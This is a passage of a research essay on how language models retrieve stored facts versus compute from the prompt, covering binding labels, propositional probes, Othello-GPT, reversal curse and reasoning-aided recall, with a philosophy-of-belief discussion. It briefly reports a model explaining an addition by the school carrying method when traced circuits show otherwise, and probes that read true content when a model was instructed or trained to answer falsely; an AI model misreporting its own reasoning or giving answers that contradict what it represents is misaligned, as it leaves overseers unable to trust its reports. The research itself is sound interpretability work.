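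If this is right, swapping the labels should change where the model places each person, even if the names and countries stay the same. The researchers tested this in LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. They estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the activations at one country and subtracted it from those at the other. The model then answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok. Its accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the labels of the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent, since the two swaps cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

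The labels also seem to be largely independent of the subject matter. In a version with three people, the researchers replaced the original labels with ones estimated from a task about coloured shapes. The model still chose the right answer 71 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent with labels from the original task and 33 per cent by chance. Accuracy fell to 47 per cent with labels from a task whose attributes were longer and came from people's biographies. The researchers also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different method.

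What the weights contribute, then, is a fairly general way of labelling pairs, much as Othello-GPT's weights contribute the rules of the game.

Later work has complicated this account for longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups of items. One example reads, in effect, that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. They inserted the final token's activations from another text into the model's run on this one. In the other text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the text ends with the question of what Ann loves.

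The model's answer then shows what those activations encode. If they encode a position in the list, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original. If they encode Ann's name, it should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves there. If they encode a pointer to the answer itself, it should answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three effects. Position was the main mechanism at the beginning and end of a list, but it explained only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the model relied mainly on the other two.

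The pointer fails when the word it points to is missing from the new text, whereas factual recall can supply a word that the prompt does not contain.

### Reading statements from the activations

If a model labels pairs in this way, anyone who can read both the words and the labels should be able to reconstruct what the text says. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that do this. Chalmers counts their work among existing attempts to read propositional attitudes from AI systems.

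Each text in the study described two people and gave each a country, an occupation and a favourite food, six statements in all. The researchers used one set of probes to detect the names, countries, occupations and foods in the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2. They used a separate measure to compare the labels and assigned each attribute to the person whose label matched best. They trained the probes on texts that followed a fixed template, then tested them on short stories that another model had written from the same facts and on Spanish translations.

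The researchers also tried to make the model answer falsely. In some tests, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." In another, they trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. The table compares the statements identified by the probes with those in the model's own answers. Each list's score is the number of statements it shares with the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 is perfect.

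| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short story | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short story, told to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The activations evidently encoded the text fairly accurately even when the model's answers contradicted it. Recovering this information required the labels. When the researchers compared activations in a random subspace instead of the one that holds the labels, the probes' score on the template texts fell from 0.99 to 0.33.

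However, the method works only in a narrow setting, where each probe selects from a fixed list of 14 to 60 values. The probes got all six statements right for only 55 per cent of the stories and 26 per cent of the Spanish texts. With three people in the text, the measure could not clearly distinguish the second person's label from the third's.

### Keeping track of a changing situation

The pairings in these texts never change, whereas the board in Othello changes with every move, because each new disc also flips some of the opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. Its top-ranked move was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases.

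Memorized games can't explain the low error rate. The researchers trained another copy of the network without any games that open with a disc on C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, even though the network had never seen the sequences it was continuing.

Their interventions on single squares also support the view that the network computes the board. The network's predictions, compared with the legal moves on the altered board, contained about 2.7 errors on average without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and which the network therefore cannot have learned from its training games. With the intervention, the average there was 0.06 errors.

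Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to read the board because linear ones got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had tested for the wrong property. The network encodes squares as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for this property were right about up to 99.6 per cent of squares. The encoding of a black disc therefore changes from "mine" to "yours" when the turn passes, even if no move has affected the disc.

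Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer of the network than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules, which don't require the whole board, may be enough once most of the squares are full. Changing the board representation in the activations still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

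*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that updates its representation as the world changes. Ordinary language models may not work like this. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. The text ended with an incomplete sentence about one box, such as "Box 1 contains the".

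The researchers trained one set of linear probes on the activations at the last token to determine which box each object was in. For objects that the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time in Meta's CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. They trained another set to determine only whether an object was in the box queried in the last sentence. These probes were right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model seems to gather the relevant objects only when it reaches the question, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

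The model also did not appear to work through the instructions one at a time in successive layers. It handles removal by attaching a tag that suppresses the removed object generally, rather than removing it from one particular box. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of mistakes, which the models then made.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed for a beaker's final contents at the tokens that described its initial contents. This made sense because the older models it studied, BART and T5, have encoders that let earlier tokens take in information from later ones. Most current language models can't do this, so whatever they compute about the final contents has to appear at a later token.

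The text determines what is in every box before the question arrives, but the model may not have computed any of it by then. A model can therefore have not yet derived something the prompt implies, just as it can have not yet retrieved a fact stored in its weights. The Othello experiments are a reason for some caution about inferring this from failed linear probes, because such probes initially failed there too, and only because researchers had not guessed how the network encoded the board.

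### Feature recall and feature combination

Input-specific and recalled content come from different places. Beckmann draws a related distinction between two operations. In feature combination, the network detects a pattern by combining simpler features. His example is an image network that recognizes a circle from the arrangement of several edges. In feature recall, one feature triggers others that the weights associate with it, as when a feature for Michael Jordan triggers one for basketball.

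He prefers "feature recall" to "factual recall" because some associations are not facts about the world. For example, being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". An association can also be false, and the network would retrieve it in the same way.

The distinction is easy to state but harder to find in the mathematics. Suppose that a layer receives two features, Michael Jordan with an activation of 2 and Chicago with an activation of 1. It multiplies them by these invented weights:

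| | Basketball | Illinois | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicago | 1 | 4 | 0 |

One way to calculate the output is column by column. Basketball gets 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, Illinois gets 2 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, and retired gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. This looks like feature combination, because each column sets how much each input contributes to one output.

The other way is to go row by row. Michael Jordan contributes 2 × (3, 0, 1) = (6, 0, 2) and Chicago contributes 1 × (1, 4, 0) = (1, 4, 0), which add up to (7, 4, 2). This looks like feature recall, because each row is a stored set of associations and the input only determines how strongly to retrieve it. Both ways give the same result because they use the same multiplications and additions.

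The key-value account of MLP layers treats each key as a pattern to detect (the reading by columns) and each value as something to retrieve (the reading by rows). This description is natural, but the mathematics would also allow the opposite reading of either matrix.

Beckmann considers accepting that the distinction is only a matter of interpretation. He also sketches a measure that might make it more than that, the connectivity ratio. For an output feature k, it is

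CRₖ = maxᵢ |wᵢₖ| / Σᵢ |wᵢₖ|

where wᵢₖ is the weight from input feature i to output feature k. The ratio is the largest absolute weight into the output divided by the sum of all the absolute weights into it. If the weights are 9, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, it is 9 / 10 = 0.9. One input dominates, which suggests recall. If an output depends equally on eight edges, each with a weight of 1, the ratio is 1 / 8 = 0.125, which suggests combination.

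Beckmann has not tested the measure on a trained network. He notes that researchers would first have to break the activations down into interpretable features. They could then check whether high ratios coincide with recognizable cases of retrieval, and whether the ratios fall into two separate groups. A continuous spread would be evidence against a sharp boundary.

Even with ideal features, the ratio can be very low for what seems to be a clear case of recall. If the features for 500 basketball players each have a weight of 3 into the basketball feature, the ratio for each player is 3 / 1,500 = 0.002. Beckmann mentions a variant that might help, which multiplies each weight by the activation of its input in a particular forward pass. When only Jordan is active, the ratio would then be close to 1. But this variant classifies what a layer does on one occasion, so the same weights could count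 as recall for one prompt and as combination for another.

A high ratio would not show that the content came from the weights either. When an attention head copies "Thailand" from Bob's sentence to the end of the prompt, a single input feature may determine the output. The ratio would then be high even though the content came from the prompt.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

If a model uses separate parts to recall facts and to draw on its prompt, the difference should be visible when the recalled fact and the prompt disagree. Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick tested this in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-2 and Pythia models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Whether a model answered "London" or "Warsaw" depended strongly on how often the country and the false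 city had appeared in its training data.

Researchers have identified some attention heads that promoted the memorized answer and others that promoted the answer given in the prompt. By changing the strength of a single head, they could raise the share of answers that followed the prompt to 88 per cent. This suggests that the two sources reach the output by at least partly different routes.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), by Francesco Ortu and colleagues, shows that a head can promote a stored fact without retrieving it, which makes the role of such heads easy to misread. Each prompt redefined a fact, for example by stating that Google developed the iPhone, and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. GPT-2 gave the true answer for about 4 per cent of these prompts. When the researchers made two late attention heads attend more strongly to the false word, the figure rose to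 about 50 per cent. The heads favoured the true answer mainly by suppressing the false one.

Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong report in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) that some of the most influential heads promote both the memorized answer and the one in the prompt. Sorting heads into memory heads and context heads is therefore at best a simplification.

Stored associations can even affect how a model represents the prompt. Feng and colleagues tested this with texts that stated the gender and occupation of two people, some of which contradicted stereotypes, for example by making the CEO a woman. They asked the model for the CEO's gender, and separately checked whether the label on "CEO" was closer to the label on "female" or the one on "male". Both methods were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the drop was considerably larger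 for the model's answers. The researchers conclude that the bias affects both the binding itself and how the model later uses it.

Hernandez and colleagues found a similar effect in the opposite direction. When the model repeated a false capital from the prompt, the true one often remained available in its representation of the country's name, so neither the stored fact nor the information in the prompt reliably erases the other.

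### Arithmetic

Arithmetic is a harder case, because people can both memorize sums and work them out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59, and found two main routes that run in parallel.

One route estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits. Its features for a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9 activate features for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual school method of carrying the one.

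The route for the last digits resembles a memorized table. The model combines features to detect a 6 and a 9, then seems to recall the 5. A table for last digits needs only 100 entries, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000. The model can therefore answer correctly without an entry for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues also found the same digit features active in other settings, such as working out the year of a journal volume, where the text contains no explicit addition.

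More evidence comes from removing weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights change in a particular direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature tends to be high for directions the model uses for all sorts of text and low for those it needs for only a few.

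Removing the directions with low curvature made the models recite far less memorized text. They also became worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions from memory. Their logical reasoning largely survived, as did their ability to answer factual questions when the prompt supplied the relevant information.

This experiment therefore groups arithmetic with factual recall, although each new sum requires some computation. But the method sorts weights by how narrowly the model uses them, not by whether they contain answers. The researchers suggest that arithmetic depends on specialized directions whether or not the model has memorized a particular sum. This kind of removal could therefore damage a circuit used only for addition, even if the circuit stored no sums.

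### Whether the difference is one of kind, degree or description

Retrieved content and computed content differ in kind. The prompt determines which country Bob lives in, and training determines which city the model will name as that country's capital. Either can change without the other. Feng and Steinhardt swapped labels so that the model treated Bob as living in France, without altering what it had learned about capitals. Stored associations can distort how a model reads the prompt, as the gender experiment showed, but the text still determines which reading is correct.

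So far, retrieving a fact and computing something about the prompt differ as operations only in how we describe them. A matrix product can correctly be read as either one. Showing that trained networks perform two distinct operations would require a successful test of the connectivity ratio, or of a better measure.

Answers differ in how much they depend on stored associations and how much on the prompt. Naming Jordan's sport depends almost entirely on stored associations once the model has recognized his name. Listing the contents of a box depends mostly on the prompt, and the weights supply general methods for following it. Producing the answer "Bangkok" takes one step of retrieving a stored fact and one step of computing something from the prompt.

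The sum of 36 and 59 does not fit anywhere on this scale. It is 95 whatever else the prompt says, so it isn't input-specific. The weights also don't need to hold it as a separate item, since they can supply facts about digits and a way of combining those facts with an estimate. Until someone asks for the sum, it may be something the model can derive but never has.

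## Facts that are stored but cannot always be reached

A language model asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club should answer Oasis. If it names another band, the fact may be missing from its weights, because it wasn't in the training data or the model was too small to retain it. But the model may also have the fact in its weights and fail to retrieve it in response to this question, and we can't tell which happened from the wrong answer alone.

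If one prompt retrieves a fact and another does not, whether the model has that fact as dispositional content depends on which prompts count as suitable conditions for activating it.

### Encoding and knowing

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts that models have not stored from facts they have stored but cannot reach. They looked only at model outputs so that they could include commercial models whose weights are not public. They used facts from Wikipedia, which most language models have probably been trained on.

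Each fact links two entities that appear one after the other in an article. For example, according to the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for the later entity, in this case Paterson. A reverse question gives Paterson's name and asks for the earlier entity, the band he formed with three former members of Friends Again.

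To test whether a model had stored the fact, the researchers recreated the context in which it had probably learned it. They gave the model the article up to just before Paterson's name and had it continue the text. Models trained to answer questions might continue in some other reasonable way, so the researchers also tried replacing the unfinished sentence with the direct question. The text before the answer averaged about 116 words and never contained the answer.

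They then asked four questions without the article. Two were direct and two were reverse, and each pair had one version close to the article's wording and one in a more conversational style. The model responded eight times to every task, and a second model graded the responses. The grade for a question *q* is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. The formula leaves out responses that were only partly correct or that the grader could not assess. If three responses are correct, one is incorrect and four are of these other kinds, the grade is 3 / 4 = 0.75.

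On this basis, Calderon and colleagues define two terms:

- A model **encodes** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks that include the article.
- A model **knows** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions.

Encoding was always tested without reasoning tokens, to make it harder for the model to work out the answer from other facts. Knowing was tested both with and without them. An encoded fact is accessible if the model also knows it, meaning that the model can produce it in other wordings and in the reverse direction.

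### Knowledge profiles

The two definitions give five possible profiles for a fact. The table shows how often each occurred in four of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested on 2,150 facts. All 13 models came from Google or OpenAI.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning tokens | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
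| Recall with reasoning | Yes | Only with reasoning tokens | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning tokens | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, among the strongest available in 2025, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning tokens they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them. Reasoning recovered more than half of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. In the models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent.

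The smallest Gemma model, with one billion parameters, failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode only 23 per cent. But recall failures rose from 13 to about 32 per cent, so the larger model stored many additional facts that it could not recall when asked at least some questions about them.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages with the fifth from the most visited. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it could recall 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones without reasoning. These figures suggest that large models now store most rare facts, at least those on Wikipedia, whereas earlier researchers typically attributed poor performance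 on rare facts to a lack of storage capacity.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose that a model passed each of these six tests with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent, even though all the tests were equally hard. If the probability for rare facts were 0.8, it would encode 96 per cent of them and know 41 per cent. A modest difference in difficulty would therefore appear as a gap of 3 percentage points in encoding and 25 in knowing.

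Results for the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. Still, the model may be able to produce a fact in the "recall failure" row in response to some ordinary questions. Larger models without reasoning failed in both directions on only 15 to 30 per cent of the facts they did not know, and failed on reverse questions alone for another 40 to 50 per cent.

### The reversal curse

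In *The Reversal Curse*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer the reverse question, which gives B and asks for A. This is surprising because a person who learns that Love and Money's bassist was Bobby Paterson can usually say which band Paterson played in.

This is less surprising if models store facts in something like key-value memories. In the earlier toy example, a key matched "Michael Jordan" and the corresponding value added basketball to the activations. That pair would not make basketball retrieve Jordan. The model would need another key that matched basketball, and training on texts that always mention Jordan first may never produce one. Researchers have offered other explanations, including the training objective of predicting each word from the words before it, and imbalances in the training data.

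Calderon and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 12 of their 13 models. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9 per cent of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions correctly for 74 per cent. This comparison applies the same standard in each direction, so the definitions can't explain the gap. The wording of the questions did not seem to matter either, since 104 statistical tests showed no significant difference between the formal and conversational versions.

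The asymmetry nearly disappeared when the models only had to recognize the answer. The researchers gave the models four options for each question. For the reverse question about Paterson, the options were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. In this multiple-choice format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

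A model could pass the recognition test using only the forward association, from the band to Bobby Paterson. When it reads "Love and Money" among the options, it may retrieve Paterson's name and match it with the one in the question. If models recognize the answer this way, the multiple-choice results confirm that the fact is in the weights, but not that it is stored in a form that works in both directions.

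It would also explain why the model can't produce the answer without the options. The prompt then contains only Paterson's name and some background, and the activations never include the name that the forward association starts from.

Reasoning tokens reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine percentage points to two. This may be because a reasoning model can write down candidate bands and check each one, which makes the reverse question more like a multiple-choice question.

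### Hidden knowledge

A model's activations sometimes seem to distinguish the right answer to a question from wrong ones even though the model does not produce the right answer. In *Inside-out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues trained probes to judge from a model's activations whether a candidate answer to a question was correct. By this test, the models had encoded some facts that they failed to generate even when the researchers sampled a very large number of answers. The researchers called this hidden knowledge.

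Such a probe reads activations that the model computes after someone supplies a candidate answer, so this is also a test of recognition. The activations at the right band's name may indicate that it fits the question, even if the question alone would never activate a representation of that band. The experiment is therefore evidence about what the weights can do with a candidate answer, but it doesn't establish that the right answer was already active while the model was producing a wrong one.

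Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge consists of facts the model could produce in a different context, such as the text from which it learned them. If so, these facts are hidden relative to a particular set of prompts, and researchers might be able to reveal them with a different prompt, without reading the activations.

### How reasoning tokens help with recall

Reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions, such as naming a band's bassist, even though these, unlike long calculations, do not seem to have intermediate steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights, on 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions.

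They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was correct. All three models did better with reasoning, and the advantage often grew with the number of attempts. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with a correct answer at higher numbers of attempts. So reasoning does more than help a model pick the right answer from those it would often give anyway. The benefit was no greater for questions that needed several facts or explicit reasoning, but there were too few of these to draw a firm conclusion.

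One hypothesis is that reasoning tokens help simply because the model computes activations for every token it processes, so more tokens give it more opportunities to retrieve information from its weights before answering. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. The model answered after reading this filler.

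The model's accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with the long filler, and on EntityQuestions it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Part of this gain could have come from switching to reasoning mode, in which the model may have had more training. But the model did consistently worse in the same mode when the filler sentence appeared only once, so the extra length must have helped.

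One question was about the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although it had written only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search it could not run. It also answered correctly after the long filler, but not after the short one.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning on the researchers' summary measure, which gives more weight to success over many attempts. For single answers, the difference seems small, since accuracy with real reasoning was 27.9 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 per cent on EntityQuestions.

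The content of the reasoning also matters. It contained candidate answers or recalled facts related to the question more often than step-by-step derivations, which were rare. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that these facts help through what they call factual priming, much as thinking of one thing helps a person recall related things.

They used another model to extract the facts from the reasoning and remove any that merely repeated the question or directly stated its answer. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, supplying the facts in reasoning mode worked as well as the full reasoning and took far less computation.

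For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal when it had to answer directly. When it reasoned first, it listed all ten. The researchers removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth and gave the model the rest of the list, and it answered "Birendra". When they gave it filler text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Similarly, a person who has memorized a list may need to recite it from the beginning to reach a particular item.

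The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list of facts. In those cases, the model would have had to pick the answer from the list rather than retrieve it unaided. Priming can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 per cent of final answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning that a search-assisted checker could assess were true, compared with 32.2 per cent when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

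### Training a model to recall what it has stored

Reasoning tokens change what a model can retrieve without changing its weights. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the weights to test whether a model could get better at answering immediately. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers training questions many times and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The model had to answer without any reasoning and was rewarded only for a correct final answer.

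The researchers removed test questions about facts that also occurred in the training questions, so the training could not have taught the models those answers. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent correct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Two other models with about seven billion parameters improved by 13 and 14 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate correct answers, without trial and error, helped much less.

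If the model didn't learn the facts during this training, it must already have had some way of producing them. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of this by sampling 128 answers to each test question before the training. They then looked at the questions that the model's single most likely answer had got wrong. The trained model got these right about 52 per cent of the time if the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and about 84 per cent of the time if it had appeared in at least 65.

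The trained model correctly answered 6 to 13 per cent of the questions for which none of the 128 samples had contained the right answer. An obvious guess would probably have appeared at least once in those samples, which suggests that some of these facts were stored in the weights but were very unlikely to be produced.

The researchers also compared how often the models gave at least one correct answer over many attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning needed only one or two attempts to match what the untrained models achieved with 16 or 32, but the difference was much smaller with 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mostly to have made the models much more likely to give answers they could already produce but rarely did.

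The training could also have taught the models what sort of answer the questions expect, such as a full date rather than a year, without making facts any easier to retrieve. But improvements carried over between most of the question sets, including sets with different styles and topics, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On SimpleQA, where the models initially got only about 4 to 5 per cent of questions right, the training made no meaningful difference. Either the models had not stored those facts, or they produced the correct answers too rarely for the training to reinforce them.

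### Recall, inference and guessing

All these results depend on the assumption that a model that gives the right answer has retrieved it from its weights. But a helpful enough cue might let the model guess the answer or infer it from other facts. For example, the opening of an article about a Scottish band contains several clues, so a model that had never stored the bassist's name might still guess a likely name.

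Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this with an example. A model might not have stored where Oasis first played, but might recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands often played. It could then infer the right answer rather than retrieve it as a stored fact.

As precautions, they chose facts whose answers a reader should not be able to guess from the preceding text, and tested encoding without reasoning tokens. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but no more than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. If reasoning worked mainly by inferring answers from other facts, it should often have succeeded even when the model had not stored the answer.

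This comparison is suggestive but not decisive because, as the researchers point out, a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Someone who has read a lot about Oasis is more likely to remember the band's first gig and better able to work out where it was.

The smallest Gemma model provides another check on guessing. Given the article, it completed only 14 per cent of the facts correctly, so competence in English is not enough to guess most answers from the articles. But a larger model has stored much more information about the world and would be better at guessing from the same clues. A stronger control would use articles about events after a model's training ended. The model cannot have stored those facts, so its success rate would measure how often it can infer or guess the answer from such a context.

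Reasoning also made the models trained for it more consistent, meaning they gave the right answer in a larger share of attempts at the same question. This counts against the idea that reasoning helps merely by producing more varied guesses. The Gemma models had no such training and were only prompted to think step by step. Reasoning made them more likely to succeed in at least one attempt but less consistent, so more varied guessing could explain much of their improvement.

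The 95 to 98 per cent figure is therefore best read as the share of facts these models can produce in a very favourable context. Most of those facts are probably in their weights in some form. The models may infer others quickly from stored facts, even without reasoning tokens.

### Which conditions count

A disposition is well defined only if it is clear what would trigger it. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" normally implies that she can do it on level ground when she is healthy and rested. If she could do it only downhill with a strong wind behind her, most people would call the statement false.

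There are no such settled conditions for language models. GPT-5 produces about 95 per cent of the facts in the test when it has the original article. For about 62 per cent of the facts, it can answer all four questions without reasoning, and this rises to about 84 per cent if it may reason when it needs to. Its weights are the same in every case. If the weights correspond to dispositional states, as Chalmers, Goldstein and Levinstein, and Beckmann propose, any of these figures could be the share of the facts that GPT-5 represents dispositionally.

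A test for whether a fact is stored is clearly too generous if the prompt may contain the answer. Every competent model is then disposed to produce every fact, and "stored" no longer means anything. A prompt that lists the first nine kings of Nepal does not contain the tenth, but it helps a great deal. Requiring a correct answer to every possible question about a fact would be too strict, because it would exclude facts that a model uses perfectly well in most situations.

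Within these limits, the right conditions for testing whether a fact is stored depend on the purpose of the test. A company worried that its model might reveal private training data should care about any prompt that could extract it, however unusual. Someone who relies on the model for facts about musicians will care more about whether it answers ordinary questions correctly. The same fact could count as stored for one purpose and not for the other, without either being mistaken about the model.

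Reinforcement learning should not count as a triggering condition, because it changes the weights. Similarly, a person who would speak French after a year of lessons does not speak French now. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, though, the training did not include the facts that the models later recalled, so the result is evidence that the original weights already held much of the necessary information, even if no ordinary prompt would have retrieved it. Philosophers have tried to use the effort that retrieval takes to determine how much help a prompt may give before the content no longer counts as held.

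### A fading memory of Mengzi

People also have memories that they can reach in some ways and not in others. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, uses such cases to defend dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. He includes dispositions to feel and think, as well as to behave. He thinks representationalists have trouble explaining beliefs that change gradually.

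*Dispositionalism, Yay!*, Ludwig's lecture slides on the paper, describes an example from the paper. A student learns that the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi debates a rival called Gaozi in passage 6A1 of the book *Mengzi*. Over the following decades, the memory gradually fades. The student becomes less sure of the name, the topic of the debate and where to find it, and needs more and more help to recall any of this.

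A representationalist can reply that the representation is still there but has become harder to retrieve. Schwitzgebel objects that it must then disappear at some particular moment, unless people never lose representations, and it is hard to see when that would be. He also finds it implausible that someone who sincerely says they don't know, and usually can't recall the passage, still believes this about Mengzi just because some trace of it remains.

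Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar example. In the example, you lost touch with an old friend called Konstantin twenty years ago. You can't immediately recall his name, but you might recall it with some effort, pick it out from a list or correct someone who gets it slightly wrong. Moore argues that representationalists can explain such cases better than dispositionalists can.

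The language models' results closely resemble both examples. A model may be able to complete an article about Love and Money, choose the band from a list and perhaps name it after some reasoning, but fail to name it immediately when asked about Paterson. The main difference is that a deployed model's weights do not fade, so ease of retrieval varies from one fact to another rather than over many years for the same fact.

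Schwitzgebel's question about when the representation disappears also arises here. Before reinforcement learning, a correct answer might appear in 60 of 128 samples, in ten, in one or in none. Yang and colleagues' results show no point on this scale below which the fact is absent, since the training recovered some facts that had never appeared in the samples. Calderon and colleagues do set a threshold, at half of the graded responses, but they chose it as a natural majority. When they tried other thresholds, the proportions changed, but the main findings held.

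This supports Schwitzgebel's view that there is often no definite answer to whether someone believes something. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* calls these in-between cases, where it is not quite right either to ascribe the belief or to deny it. A model that completes the article but gets all four questions wrong, even with reasoning, has only a small part of the pattern Schwitzgebel associates with believing the fact, so it would be odd to say it believes Paterson co-founded the band.

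But the results also support Moore's view that something stored can explain why the dispositions occur together. Whether a model could complete the article helped predict whether reasoning would enable it to answer the questions. A common source in the weights for both abilities would explain this, whereas a list of the model's dispositions would only record that they tend to go together. Schwitzgebel can accept this argument about what causes the model's answers, because he doesn't deny that stored representations might underlie a person's dispositions. He denies only that believing consists in having those representations.

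A gradual decline in recall does not show that the stored fact itself comes in degrees. The fact may remain intact while the cues that retrieve it stop working one by one, or the fact itself may degrade. Behaviour alone would not distinguish these possibilities in the student of Mengzi or in a model that gives the correct answer in ten samples out of 128.

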